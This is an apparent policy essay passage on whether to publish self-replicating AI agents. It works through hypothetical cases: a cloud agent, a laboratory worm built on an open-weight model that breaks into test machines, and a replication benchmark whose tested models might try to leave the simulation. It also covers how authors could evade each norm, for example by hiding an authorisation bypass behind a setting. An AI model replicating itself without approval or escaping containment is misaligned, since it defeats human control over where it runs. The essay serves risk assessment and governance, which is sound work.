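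To find out what publishing Tenant would add, the company removes the limits and connects the agent to the strongest open-weight model it can run. It tells the agent to spread across a closed network of 20 machines with common weaknesses. Over ten runs, Tenant compromises an average of three machines. The same model in general-purpose agent software, which anyone can already download, also averages three. The test would probably reveal a large difference but can't detect a small one.

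The company gives the model provider and two large hosting companies two weeks' notice so they can learn to recognise Tenant's traffic, then publishes everything. Code hosts allow publication, but the copies must share the customer's model account to comply with Anthropic's rules.

The company should publish Tenant in full, with the limits switched on, because Tenant without its limits spreads no better than software that is already public. If the altered version had taken over 12 machines instead of three, the company should have kept the code private and offered Tenant only as a service on its own servers. The company should repeat the test before each major version, since a bad result can still stop the next release even though it can't undo the last one.

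#### Burrow, a laboratory worm

Burrow is a worm that a university group built around a local open-weight model. It works out for itself how to break into each machine, and it reaches 24 of the 40 machines on the group's test network.

Burrow would need great care under all five properties, for the same reasons as the Toronto worm. The group's containment is good. There is no outside connection, and the group has tested its stop command on crashed and overloaded machines, but these measures would not protect anyone from copies run by strangers. A member of the group suggests publishing a version that patches machines, but that version would still have to break into them.

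The group runs the same comparison as Tenant's developers. Burrow's model reaches only four of the 40 machines when it runs in general-purpose agent software. Most of the worm's ability therefore comes from the group's own software, and publishing that software would give attackers the part they lack.

The group reports each flaw the worm used to the company that can fix it and warns the national cyber agency. It publishes a redacted paper and the test network on the same day. Security companies can send in their products for the group to test against Burrow.

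Twenty outside laboratories ask for the code itself. If each had a 0.1% chance of letting it loose, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2%, compared with 63% for 1,000 anonymous downloads. A leak from any of them could still make the code public permanently, so the group invites the laboratories to visit and run their experiments on its machines.

GitHub's rules would allow the group to post the source code, so the group would have to judge for itself whether to do so. In Britain, it would also have to consider whether it believed criminal use was likely.

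Under the proposed norms, the group should withhold the code and publish the paper and the test network, because Burrow's software reached 24 machines and general-purpose software reached only four. If general-purpose software had done about as well, publishing the code would have added little for attackers, and the group could have considered releasing it, as Palisade did with its experiment. The group would still have needed to show that the code would help defenders in a way the paper could not.

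#### Yardstick, a test suite that doesn't spread

Yardstick measures whether a model can carry out each step of replication inside a simulated network: obtaining a machine, moving files to it and starting a program there. The program is a dummy that records its arrival and stops, so no working agent reaches the second machine.

Antivirus companies have used a similar idea for more than 30 years. EICAR, a European antivirus research institute, provides a harmless test file that antivirus programs treat as a virus. According to AMTSO's *Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti Malware Testing* (2018), the file's uses include checking that a product is correctly installed and seeing what it does when it finds a virus. The file can't measure how well a product would catch an unfamiliar virus, because products are designed to recognise the file. Yardstick is also limited because, like RepliBench,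 it can't show whether a model could combine the steps.

Because Yardstick doesn't copy itself, it has none of the five worrying properties, and there is no spreading for its benefits to justify. The main containment risk is that the models people test with it could try to leave the simulation, so it is designed to run without an internet connection.

Publication would help buyers and regulators compare models. It could also help attackers choose a model for a worm, or train one by rewarding it for passing the tests. The release therefore leaves out a third of the tasks and all the worked solutions. The private tasks also help detect cheating, since a model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

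Before publishing any scores, the authors notify the developers of any model that passed every step. They then release Yardstick's software and public tasks, which GitHub's rules permit. If they also distribute Yardstick through npm, they should label it as dual-use.

The authors should publish most of Yardstick, because nothing in the suite helps much with building a real replicator. They checked this by asking a colleague with a coding agent to replace the dummy with a working agent. After two days, the colleague had saved almost no time compared with starting from scratch. If the change had taken ten minutes, Yardstick would have been a replicator with one part missing, and the authors should have treated it like Burrow.

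### Where the norms agree and conflict

| Norm | Tenant | Burrow | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish working replicators | Withhold, if the rule covers authorised copying | Withhold | Publish |
| Openness by default | Publish | Publish, unless the group can show a specific harm | Publish, including the tasks unless withholding them prevents a specific harm |
| Grading by properties | Publish with the limits on | Withhold the code | Publish |
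| Red line on replication | Depends on what counts as approval | Withhold | Publish |

All four norms support publishing most of Yardstick. The antivirus associations recommended harmless demonstrations at Calgary, and the IDAIS statement calls for better tests of whether systems cross its lines. The norms also nearly agree on Burrow. Supporters of openness would require the group to explain itself, and they could check an explanation like the comparison between 24 machines and four.

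The proposed norms differ most on Tenant. A ban on every working replicator would cover it, although it intrudes on systems no more than an autoscaler does. The ban is meant to prevent malware, so applying it here would block a useful product and protect almost nobody. Under the Beijing statement, it is unclear whether a customer who permits ten copies has approved each one. The statement's phrase "approval and assistance" suggests that a person must help every time, whereas the Global Call's "authorization" could cover a limit set in advance. Allowing a preset limit is more sensible for routine work, provided the agent can't raise it.

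The norms also apply at different times. The red line, like the old rule against creating malware, could forbid Burrow before anyone had built it, while openness and grading mainly concern what happens after it is built. A strict ban on building such worms would prevent accidents, but also the experiments that show how close other people's models are to the red line. An exception for closed laboratories would allow those experiments.

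### How authors could evade each norm

The ban on publishing replicators is easy to evade by leaving something out. A release of Burrow could include everything except the few lines that start a new copy, and a reader with a coding agent could replace them quickly. AMTSO had similar trouble defining new malware, since specialists disagreed about whether compressing an existing sample in a new way created a new one. Professional sanctions are also weaker than they were. AVAR can expel a member and Sophos can refuse to hire someone, but neither threat matters much to an AI developer with no interest in joining AVAR or working for Sophos. The profession's disapproval was already less uniform by 2005. Calgary's next course, on writing spam and spyware, was received more warmly, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*, and the head of one security company said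 he would prefer to hire people with such training. Spam and spyware don't normally copy themselves, which may explain part of the difference.

Openness by default depends on each author's honesty about harm. A company could cite safety to hide an embarrassing flaw, and a careless author could claim there was no specific harm. Even honest authors will sometimes misjudge the danger. If ten groups each have a worm like Burrow, and each independently has a 10% chance of deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%, and the most optimistic group then decides for all of them. Review by another team would help, but nobody can force an author to request it.

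An author can evade a graded norm by advertising limits that don't matter. Tenant's README could state that the program copies itself only with authorisation, while a single setting turned the authorisation check off. A reviewer who tested only the released version would miss this. Grading needs someone outside the project to modify the code and retest it, but nobody has that job for programs on GitHub. Conferences could require this test for papers, and companies could require it before buying an agent, but neither requirement would apply to a hobbyist.

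The red line has the most prominent supporters but no means of enforcement yet. The IDAIS statement proposes that governments register the most powerful models and make access to world markets depend on an international audit. Those measures could influence a company like Z.ai, but they would do little about a student who publishes a framework that calls someone else's model.

Governments have also moved slowly. In September 2026, more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control. That month, CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect complained in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that companies still set, measure and judge their own limits. The statement, whose sponsors include the Global Call's organisers, focused on AI that improves itself rather than on replication. The scientists behind the Beijing statement have shifted their emphasis too.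 At their 2026 London meeting, they focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if they meet that deadline, the framework will arrive almost a year after the Global Call's deadline for an agreement with enforcement in place.
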